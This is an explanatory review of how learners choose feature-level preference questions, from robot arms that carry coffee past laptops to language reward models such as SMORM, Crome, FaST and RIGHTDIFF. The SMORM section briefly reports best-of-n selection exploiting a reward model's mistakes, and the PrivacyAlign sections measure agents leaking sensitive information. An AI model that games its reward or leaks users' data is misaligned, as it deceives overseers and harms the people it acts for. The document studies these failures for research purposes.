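Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people might be better informed after thinking about their reasons, but argue that the resulting change in attitude can have bad consequences. Hauser, Dong and Ding see more value in reflection, and suggest in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* that people may need tasks that make them think about their preferences before they can describe them well. If so, the first few feature answers may be the least reliable, and a short warm-up would improve the rest.

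If people make their overall choice before answering the feature questions, the questions can't affect that choice, but they can still affect choices on later pairs. A study could measure this effect by giving one group example comparisons and another group full queries, then having both groups judge the same new pairs without feature questions. If the groups chose differently, the researchers could test them again a week later to see whether the difference lasted.

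## How can a learner choose which features to ask about?

Peng and colleagues' method asks about every feature of every pair, which can waste many questions on features that don't matter to the person. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), each task for an AI assistant had 20 to 30 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, but the simulated users cared about only two to four. If three out of 15 criteria matter, a learner that asks about five at random will find one of the three on average, and 26% of the time it will find none.

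Bose and colleagues choose each question using correlations learned from other users. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, the learner asks about formal definitions next. Five questions chosen this way did only as well as six random ones. The correlations helped more by letting the learner predict preferences it hadn't asked about.

People seem to like feature questions. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz studied three kinds of question a robot can ask: requests for labels, requests for demonstrations and questions about features. According to Georgia Tech, 72% of participants called the feature questions the smartest.

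A learner without data from other users must work out what it lacks from what this person has already taught it.

### Neglected or unimportant?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee. A person guiding the arm might always keep the cup upright but move it past a laptop at widely varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about the laptop.

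The researchers' model gives each feature its own noise coefficient κⱼ, which represents how much attention the person paid to that feature:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(κ₁θ₁φ₁ + … + κₙθₙφₙ).

Here φⱼ is the movement's value on feature j, added up over time. The attention coefficient and the feature weight appear only as a product. If either is zero, the feature has no effect on the demonstration, so a learner can't tell from demonstrations alone whether the person overlooked the feature or doesn't care about it.

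### The variance test

Features that a person attends to should vary little between demonstrations, and neglected ones should vary more. The robot tests for this in three steps:

1. It computes the variance of each feature across the demonstrations.
2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated demonstrators who attended to the feature and one from demonstrators who ignored it.
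3. It calculates the probability of each possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set.

The learner needs the reference distributions because a variance that is large for one feature may be normal for another. Suppose the observed variance in laptop distance is five times as likely when the person ignores the laptop as when they pay attention to it. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person ignored the laptop is now 5/6.

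This test can fail if the laptop is at the edge of the table and every path passes it at about the same distance. The variance is then low in both cases, and the reference distributions overlap.

Features that don't matter also vary widely, so the researchers have GPT-5.2 remove those a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names the remaining neglected features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

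### What the new demonstrations taught

When learning from the original demonstrations, the robot uses a low attention coefficient for the neglected features and a high one for the rest. For the new demonstrations, it does the reverse.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm. They gave new demonstrations in three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot's own attempt, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The score was the true reward of the movements chosen using the learned reward function, divided by the range of possible rewards. It rose by 0.021 when people heard the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot's attempt.

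However, the researchers used the separate attention coefficients only when the robot had named the feature. Without the coefficients, the score in that condition fell by 0.017, much as in the others. When they used the coefficients in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the measured gain therefore came from the coefficients. Merker and colleagues argue that naming the feature justifies using them, since the robot otherwise has no way to identify what the person attended to.

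The request was also ambiguous. *Robots That Know What to Ask* reports in an appendix that some people responded by showing a safe working distance from the laptop, while others moved the cup as far away as possible. A comparison avoids this problem because the person only has to choose between two movements.

### Correcting the prior

An established approach is to form an initial belief about the feature weights from demonstrations, then refine it with comparisons, as in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020). But if the person neglected a feature in the demonstrations, the initial belief may be confidently wrong about it, and the first few comparisons go towards correcting the error.

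In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up to their paper on demonstrations, Merker and colleagues correct the belief before asking anything. They approximate this belief with a Gaussian distribution and use the variance test and a language model to divide the features into three groups. The table shows a made-up example, with each weight written as a mean ± one standard deviation.

| Feature | Group | Belief from demonstrations | Corrected prior |
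|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to person | Underspecified | −0.2 ± 0.1 | Flat |
| Distance to apple | Irrelevant | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.105 |

The correction keeps the robot's belief about well-taught features. It flattens the prior for underspecified features, so the robot learns about them only from the comparisons. If the true weight on distance to the person is 0.5, the original belief was seven standard deviations away.

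For irrelevant features, the prior is centred on zero, and its width depends on the language model's confidence. The researchers query the model about each feature ten times. They calculate the prior's precision, which is one divided by its variance, by multiplying the share of "irrelevant" votes by the median precision of the well-taught features. In the example, that median is 100, so nine "irrelevant" votes out of ten give a precision of 0.9 × 100 = 90, or a standard deviation of 0.105.

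### Choosing pairs by mutual information

The robot then selects the pair of movements whose answer should tell it most about the weights. The measure is *mutual information*, which Bıyık and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019 as an alternative to expected volume removed:

mutual information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known.

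The second term is the person's own unpredictability. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely:

| Pair of movements | Chance of choosing A under each set | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if weights were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sets disagree | 95% and 5% | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| The two sets agree | 70% and 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits | 0 |
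| The movements are identical | 50% and 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |

Expected volume removed would give the first and last pairs the same score. Mutual information is higher for pairs whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

With the corrected prior, the robot is most uncertain about the underspecified features, so this rule tends to select pairs of movements that differ on them. A pair that differs only in distance to the laptop teaches the robot little, because it already has a good estimate of that weight.

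A learner can also use the measure to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, from the value of its information, and stop when the result is negative for every question.

### Telling the person what to look at

The robot can also tell the person which features it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on those when comparing the movements. Let dⱼ be the difference between movements A and B on feature j. The Bradley–Terry model with attention coefficients is

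P(A chosen over B) = σ(κ₁θ₁d₁ + … + κₙθₙdₙ).

Without an explanation, every feature has the same positive coefficient, κ₀. With one, the named features keep κ₀ and the others have a coefficient of zero.

A pair that is equal on the named features then gives no information. The named features have a difference of zero and the others have a coefficient of zero, so the sum is zero and the predicted chance of choosing A is 50%, whatever the weights are. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every set of weights by the same ½, which leaves the belief unchanged. The robot learns nothing even if the person chooses A because it stays much further from the laptop.

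### How this differs from a feature comparison

The person still makes only one choice, between two whole movements, whereas Peng and colleagues also ask about each feature separately.

If the robot names only one feature and the person considers only that feature, the answer has probability σ(κ₀θⱼdⱼ), the same as a feature comparison with θ inside the loss. But this question replaces the ordinary example comparison, so the robot doesn't also learn which movement the person prefers overall.

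If the robot asks about two features together, the person's choice depends on the weighted sum of those features. The choice gives information about the trade-off between them, which separate feature comparisons may not provide, but it doesn't show which option the person prefers on each feature.

### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying either a coffee cup or a sharp utensil. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They tested all 20 cases in which the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two relevant features. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test movements that the learned reward function ranked highest.

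Without explanations, the corrected prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the utensil scene, when the demonstrations had reflected neither the distance to the person nor whether the utensil pointed at that person. The averages are a better guide to typical gains than this best case.

Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features. The Gaussian approximation alone did slightly worse than the standard method, so it doesn't explain the gain.

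Adding explanations had mixed results. When the demonstrations had neglected two features, scores were about the same with and without explanations. When they had neglected one, scores peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The model limits the Euclidean norm of the weight vector to 1, so as the weight on the named feature grows, the others have to shrink. If it reaches 0.9, no other weight can exceed 0.44. The answers don't show how to trade off the named feature against the others, so they can't correct this.

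### Results with people

Twelve people each tried all four combinations of prior and explanation. For each combination, they did two tasks and answered ten comparisons in each. The researchers told them the goals, which included keeping the cup upright and staying away from the laptop and the person.

| Prior | Robot names the feature | Reward gain over first row, in standard deviations | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
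|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected | No | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Uncorrected | Yes | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The gains are divided by their standard deviation across participants, so 5.84 partly reflects how consistent the gain was. All participants started from the same simulated demonstrations, which probably made the results more consistent than if people had taught the robot themselves.

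Explanations also made the comparisons easier and reduced the reported workload. In the simulation, explanations with the uncorrected prior eventually did worse than no explanations. The results probably differ because simulated users weigh every feature correctly without an explanation, while real people struggle to do so. Participants' rankings of the four combinations did not differ significantly.

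### When the grouping is wrong

The user study gave the robot the correct groups, so it didn't test what happens when the variance test or the language model makes a mistake. The consequences depend on the error:

- If the robot treats a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate. Some simulations started with lower scores for this reason, but further comparisons can restore the estimate.
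- If it treats a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps a misleading weight and has little reason to ask about it.
- If it treats a relevant feature as irrelevant, it sets the weight close to zero. With explanations, the feature's attention coefficient is also zero, so the answers can't directly correct the mistake.

The last error is a particular risk for people with unusual preferences, because the researchers ask the language model what a typical person would consider necessary and tell it to label unclear cases as irrelevant. The robot also keeps the same groups throughout, even if the answers suggest that the grouping is wrong.

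### When people attend to other features anyway

The explanation can backfire if people don't follow it. Suppose the robot asks someone to focus on distance to the person. Movement A stays 1 unit further from the person than movement B does, but passes 2 units closer to the laptop. The true weights are 0.5 for distance to the person and 0.6 for distance to the laptop, and κ₀ is 1.

Someone who attends only to the named feature chooses A 62% of the time. Someone who also considers the laptop gives A a total lead of 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and chooses it only 33% of the time. The robot treats these answers as unaffected by the laptop, so after enough of them it learns a weight of −0.7 on distance to the person. The learned reward would then favor moving closer to people.

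These errors may partly cancel over many pairs if the laptop counts in favour of each side equally often. On a crowded table, though, moving away from one object often means moving towards another. The selection rule doesn't avoid such pairs, because it ignores differences in unnamed features when there is an explanation.

One participant in the user study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Small positive coefficients for the other features would allow for partial attention. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes more certain, but do not specify when or by how much.

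## Does the method carry over to language models?

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that trains a language reward model on people's comparisons of single attributes together with their overall comparisons. Researchers have tried parts of the method separately, usually with scores instead of comparisons or with a language model answering instead of a person.

### What makes text harder

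Each mushroom in Peng and colleagues' task comes with six features and their values, but a chatbot response has no fixed list of features. A learner could ask about correctness, tone, humour or hundreds of other attributes, and has to estimate the value of each from the text.

Many of these attributes are correlated. A factual error usually makes a response less helpful, and a more thorough response is usually longer. If the differences between responses on two attributes have a correlation of 0.9, a learner would need about five times as many overall comparisons, or 1/(1 − 0.9²), to estimate the two feature weights as precisely as it could for uncorrelated attributes. That should make feature questions more valuable for text than for mushrooms, provided that people can judge the attributes separately and don't rate a response they like highly on all of them.

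Some attributes are barely related at all. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, studied AI agents that send messages on a person's behalf. They measured how often nine existing models leaked sensitive information, how often they omitted something the task needed, and how often they did neither. Those three rates imply a correlation between −0.11 and 0.11 for leaks and omissions, depending on the model. Knowing that a message leaks therefore tells a learner almost nothing about whether it omits something. (Language models made these ratings, using people's annotations of other responses as a guide.)

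Text also doesn't allow the simple swaps that pragmatic augmentation relies on, because exchanging the toxicity of two answers would mean rewriting both.

### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

In Anthropic's hh-rlhf data set, raters judged each pair on only one attribute. They chose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful response in the other, as the forum post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* explains. A reward model trained on both parts together doesn't learn which attribute the rater was judging.

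*Safe RLHF* (2023) asks people to compare responses separately on helpfulness and safety. Raters agreed with each other on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the safety comparisons, but on only 61.7% of single overall judgements. If all pairs were equally hard and raters answered independently, each rater would pick the more popular answer about 81%, 79% and 74% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, those rates correspond to score gaps of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1 between the two responses. The narrower questions therefore seem to have made the answers somewhat less noisy.

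The answers train two networks, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. This resembles the joint loss at β = 1, because no overall comparison determines the trade-off between the two attributes. The developer sets that trade-off by choosing the limit.

A limit needs a zero point, which comparisons can't provide. Raters therefore also label each response as safe or unsafe, and the cost model learns to score safe responses below zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that even then, nothing formally guarantees that the trained system will stay within the limit.

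In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), systems trained on separate judgements did significantly better than systems trained on a single overall judgement. But the two groups also used different training algorithms, and separate judgements provide two answers per pair instead of one, so the gain can't all be credited to the wording of the questions. The study also never trained one reward model on both kinds of data.

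A narrower question isn't always easier to answer. In Tamber and colleagues' data, two raters agreed on whether a response leaked something 78.4% of the time, about as often as they agreed on which response was better overall (78.1%). They agreed on whether a response omitted something 75.8% of the time, but mostly because they rarely reported omissions. Raters marked 16.5% of responses as omitting something, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time.

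The raters hadn't seen the emails and memories the agent had used, so they judged whether a response had left something out largely by comparing it with the other response. People can answer a question about a single attribute only if they have the information it requires.

### Scores in place of comparisons

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) created the HelpSteer data set because existing data showed which responses were more helpful but not why. A model trained on such data can learn to prefer long responses even when they are unhelpful. HelpSteer has 37,000 samples with scores for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. Its successor, HelpSteer2, has about 20,000 samples that people scored.

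Unlike a single comparison, a score shows how large a difference is, but it also depends on how each rater uses the scale. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) puts more weight on the overall judgement. Its guidelines for AI judges treat level of detail and creativity as parts of helpfulness, and require a judge to rank two responses even if their scores are the same.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) show how to produce an overall reward from attribute scores in two steps. They first trained language models to predict the five HelpSteer2 scores. They then tried many sets of weights and kept the one that best matched the overall choices in a validation set. As in the sequential training described earlier, the scores train the predictors and the comparisons determine the weights. The search allowed a negative weight, which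 makes sense for an attribute such as verbosity.

### Two heads on one representation

Zhang and colleagues train on comparisons and scores at the same time. In their model, called SMORM, a language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, f. One linear head uses f to compute an overall reward, and another uses it to predict the attribute scores. The loss is

−log σ(w · (f(chosen) − f(rejected))) + ‖M f(response) − attribute scores‖²,

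where w and M are the weights of the two heads. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the comparisons, and the second is the squared error, averaged over the scored responses. The two data sets don't need to contain the same responses.

Without a weighting coefficient, the balance still depends on the scoring scale, because doubling the scale would quadruple the squared error for the same relative mistakes.

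As with Nayak and colleagues' reason tags, the attribute scores can affect the overall reward only by changing the shared representation.

The main test used RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs in which one response is known to be better. It covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The table shows the average accuracy of the overall reward across these four categories. "Best alternative" is the best of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared with theirs. None of those alternatives used attribute scores.

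| Base model | Training data | Comparisons only | Best alternative | With attribute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 scores | 64.2% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback scores | 68.2% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 scores | 68.5% | 76.4% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback scores | 76.3% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

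The scores in UltraFeedback come from a GPT model, while those in HelpSteer2 come from people. Attribute scores helped in all four cases, and they helped more when there were fewer comparisons. In the first row, over half of the gain came from the safety category, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.1%. The best alternative in each row regularised the reward model with an extra training task, and achieved most of the same improvement without any information about attributes.

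Joint training improved the attribute predictions too. With Mistral 7B and the smaller data sets, a model trained only on attribute scores reached 66.0% when Zhang and colleagues averaged its predictions into one reward. Joint training raised this to 79.9%, higher than the 77.8% from the overall head. A simple average is an odd choice of weights, though, because it rewards length if a higher verbosity score means a longer response.

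In these tests, the joint model trains on both the comparison pairs and the HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback responses, so it has more data than a model trained on only one kind, as well as an extra loss. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is fairer because Zhang and colleagues kept only the scored responses that the comparison data already contained. Accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.6%, so the scores seem to help even without new responses. In a similar test of the attribute head, they created the comparisons from the attribute scores, and joint training raised accuracy from 51.3% to 56.8%.

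A gain of this size isn't unusual in reward modelling. Ahrabian and colleagues found that replacing the usual Llama base model with the best one of similar size improved results by 3% to 14%.

### What the SMORM theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every response,

average attribute reward ≥ c × overall reward − ε.

A response with a high overall reward should then also do reasonably well on the attributes, even if a developer uses only the overall head. The theorem makes four assumptions:

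- The numbers in f stay within a fixed bound.
- The representations vary in every direction, so no combination of the numbers in f is redundant.
- The attribute scores, taken together, don't tend to fall as the overall reward rises.
- Training has found the best possible weights for both heads.

The third assumption allows one attribute to conflict with people's choices, as long as the others make up for it. It would fail if the attributes mostly counted against a response.

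The bound is useful only if ε is small. If f is bounded, any two linear rewards, even unrelated ones, satisfy an inequality of this form with a large enough ε. The theorem also concerns the average, so a response could have a high overall reward and still be badly wrong on one attribute.

The experiments on reward hacking are more informative. Zhang and colleagues generated up to 405 responses per prompt, selected the one with the highest reward and scored it with a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. With an ordinary reward model based on Gemma 2B, the selected responses got worse as the number of candidates increased, which means selection was exploiting the reward model's mistakes. With joint training, the selected responses kept improving. However, the larger model is also a learned approximation, so it may share some of the smaller model's mistakes.

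### Editing one attribute at a time

Pairs of texts that differ on only one feature could replace feature comparisons. They are hard to find, but a language model can write them. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use this idea in a method called Crome:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
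2. It rewrites an answer to make one of these attributes better or worse, changing as little else as possible.
3. The improved version gets the label "better" in its pair, and the worsened version gets the label "worse".
4. The method creates tied pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question.
5. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or finds difficult.

No person answers a question about an attribute. Gemini chooses the attributes, and the editing instruction determines the label.

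The tied pairs deal with side effects of the editing. Suppose Gemini makes an explanation of photosynthesis clearer but also longer. A reward model could learn from this pair to reward clarity or to reward length. In a tied pair, both versions are attached to a question about repairing a bicycle. Neither answers it, so the clarity of the explanation no longer matters, but one is still longer. Training the model to score them equally discourages it from rewarding length.

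The loss for a tie counts half an answer for each side, as in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' work on robots. (The published formula has an extra minus sign, which would push the two scores apart. This is probably a typo, since the text describes the opposite effect.)

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench for reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. RRM, an earlier method, also adds artificial pairs but doesn't edit individual attributes.

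| Base model | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were usually in safety, but it did slightly worse than RRM on the harder chat questions with two of the three base models. Crome was more robust to changes that shouldn't affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. It beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes with Gemma 2 9B and a version of the reward model that scores both responses together.

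In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 responses to the same prompt. When GPT-4 compared the picks, Crome's beat the standard model's 45% of the time, lost 22% and tied 33%.

The tied pairs contributed to these results, since every version of the method with some kind of tied pair did better than the version with only edited pairs. Part of Crome's success therefore comes from teaching the model what to ignore, which is also the purpose of pragmatic augmentation. Crome infers nothing from what a user leaves unmentioned, but it does depend on what Gemini labels as important. If a person particularly values brevity, the tied pairs would make the reward model less likely to learn that preference.

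Srivastava and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of the method, in which the number of edited pairs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes, so a reward model could learn to ignore many of them. They assume that the edits are perfect. They also assume that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one, which is not true in the photosynthesis example.

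### Finding the features automatically

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing feature list. The goal is to learn one user's preferences from fewer than 100 choices. Every user gets the same questionnaire and picks a favourite from several possible responses to each question.

GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, but not anyone's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the responses differ. One might be "How much humor or playfulness is present in the explanation?" A smaller language model then scores every response on every feature from 1 to 5. To allow for uncertainty, the method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives a 40% chance to 3 and 60% to 4, the response gets 3.6.

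The reward is again a weighted sum of these feature scores, and a softmax over the rewards gives the chance that the user picks each response. Training changes only the 20 feature weights, which takes about seven seconds on a CPU for eight users. Training ordinary reward models for the same users took about 50 minutes on a GPU.

The researchers tested the method on ten fantasy characters choosing actions in a role-playing game and on eight users with different tastes in explanations. With the better of two scoring models, it predicted 69.4% of the characters' choices and 75.3% of the users' choices. Ordinary reward models that started from the same language model predicted 63.9% and 72.0%, and guessing would have been right 33% and 25% of the time. The ordinary reward models fitted at least 96% of their training choices, so they were overfitting. With the other scoring model, the method's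 advantage almost disappeared.

GPT-4o made all the choices in these tests after reading a description of each character or user. The eight users covered every combination of three simple preferences, such as concise or detailed answers. That suits a reward based on a short list of features, but real people's preferences may not fit such a list as well.

The results for one character suggest that feature weights can let a language model go beyond the options the character has seen. Grog, an aggressive barbarian, had only fairly mild actions to choose from, and an AI judge gave his choices an average of 2.9 out of 5 for how well they suited him. After Thonet and colleagues trained a language model with his learned reward, its new actions averaged 3.3.

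FaST does not use feature-level queries, but it could. Its features have descriptions and a score for every response, which is all that Basu and colleagues' importance question requires. A user who picks a funny, simple explanation could say whether the humor or the simplicity decided the choice. The answer would help most with features that usually occur together in the questionnaire.

A program can also compute features by fixed rules or with specialised models. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four features to ordinary reward models: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request and how similar it is to the prompt. They measured performance on hh-rlhf with a score where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. All ten language models they tried scored below 0.74 without the features, and the best reached 0.84 with them.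 Individual features had weak effects but combinations mattered, so a simple sum of features may not describe preferences between texts.

### Judging difference by difference

A language model can answer feature comparisons in almost the same form as Peng and colleagues' participants did. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) includes prompts for judging which of two responses is more harmless, helpful, correct or coherent. The model may answer only A or B, so it must pick one response as more correct even when both are equally correct.

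*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets the questions depend on the pair of responses. Its reward model is a language model that writes out its judgement in four stages. It first lists the differences between the two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, decides for each criterion which response wins or whether they tie, and finally chooses the better response. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user's request makes them relevant.

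A larger language model wrote the training examples. To stop it from inventing criteria to justify the response it favoured, the researchers hid the full responses while it turned the differences between them into criteria. They discarded examples in which its final choice disagreed with the original preference label or its quotations didn't appear in the responses. The remaining examples also provided reference lists of the differences that mattered.

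The model then practised on new pairs with reinforcement learning. Its training reward was

(1 if it chose the right response, otherwise 0) × share of the reference list it found.

If the list has four items and the model finds three, it gets 0.75 when its overall choice is right and 0 when it is wrong. In contrast, a correct answer about a feature lowers the joint loss even when the overall choice is wrong. Chen and colleagues also tried a sum, which did worse.

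Only the model's first n claims count, where n is the number of items in the reference list, and each claim can match only one item. Without the limit on claims, the model listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

The table compares versions based on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style. The last three columns come from a test on HelpSteer3. "Right for other reasons" means the model chose correctly without citing the reference evidence.

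| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Reference evidence found | Right for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Plus reward for the overall choice | 85.4% | 71.8% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Plus sum of both rewards | 85.1% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Plus product of both rewards | 86.1% | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

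The second row illustrates why overall answers may not be enough. Rewarding only the overall choice improved accuracy on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where shortcuts based on style fail. The model also found much less of the evidence. Adding a reward for the right differences reversed both declines.

The full method averaged 81.1% over the two benchmarks, compared with 79.6% for GPT-4o, the best proprietary judge in the comparison. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with current models. On RewardBench alone, GPT-4o and several older reward models that output a single score did better than the full method.

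The HelpSteer3 test was meant to show whether the model relies on the same differences as people. It used pairs on which human annotators agreed, but another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference evidence for those pairs. The 79.6% therefore measures agreement with a model's reconstruction of people's reasons. HelpSteer3 was also one of the four sources of training data, which would make the test easier than one on unfamiliar data.

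### The closest test with human answers

Laguna and colleagues' concept bottleneck learns from comparisons of responses, both overall and on single concepts, but language models rather than people supplied its labels. PKU-SafeRLHF has both kinds of comparison, so researchers could train one reward model on both.

Tamber and colleagues came closest to doing this with human answers. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of agent responses. Each person marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant, chose the better response overall and explained why.

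The researchers trained a reward model on the leak labels and the overall preferences. For each pair, the model writes a line of reasoning, a yes-or-no leak label for each response and then a preference score. During training, it earns a reward for matching people on both the labels and the preference. This resembles the joint loss, except that each leak label describes one response instead of comparing the two.

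On 200 new pairs, the trained models correctly predicted the overall preference 77–83% of the time, compared with 43–52% before training. The accuracy of their leak labels rose from 44–49% to 77–82%. The published comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the preferences alone, so we can't tell whether the leak labels improved the preference predictions.

The researchers left the omission labels out of this training because people had marked so few omissions. They also tried a second kind of reward, in which an untrained language model is given people's annotations of two earlier responses to a prompt and compares new responses to the same prompt. Those annotations include the omission labels and written explanations. The table shows the average results for three small agents trained with each reward.

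| Reward used to train the agent | Responses that leak | Responses that omit something | Responses that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 64.6% | 48.0% | 17.1% |
| Reward model trained on leak labels and preferences | 36.6% | 60.6% | 23.4% |
| Language model reading the annotations | 36.9% | 50.6% | 29.3% |

Both rewards reduced leaks by about the same amount, but with the trained reward model, the agents left out much more of what the task needed. The overall preferences could have taught the reward model that omissions matter, but evidently not strongly enough. Asking about one attribute may have made the model give less weight to another. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two rewards also differ in whether they use written explanations and have access to annotations for the prompt at hand.
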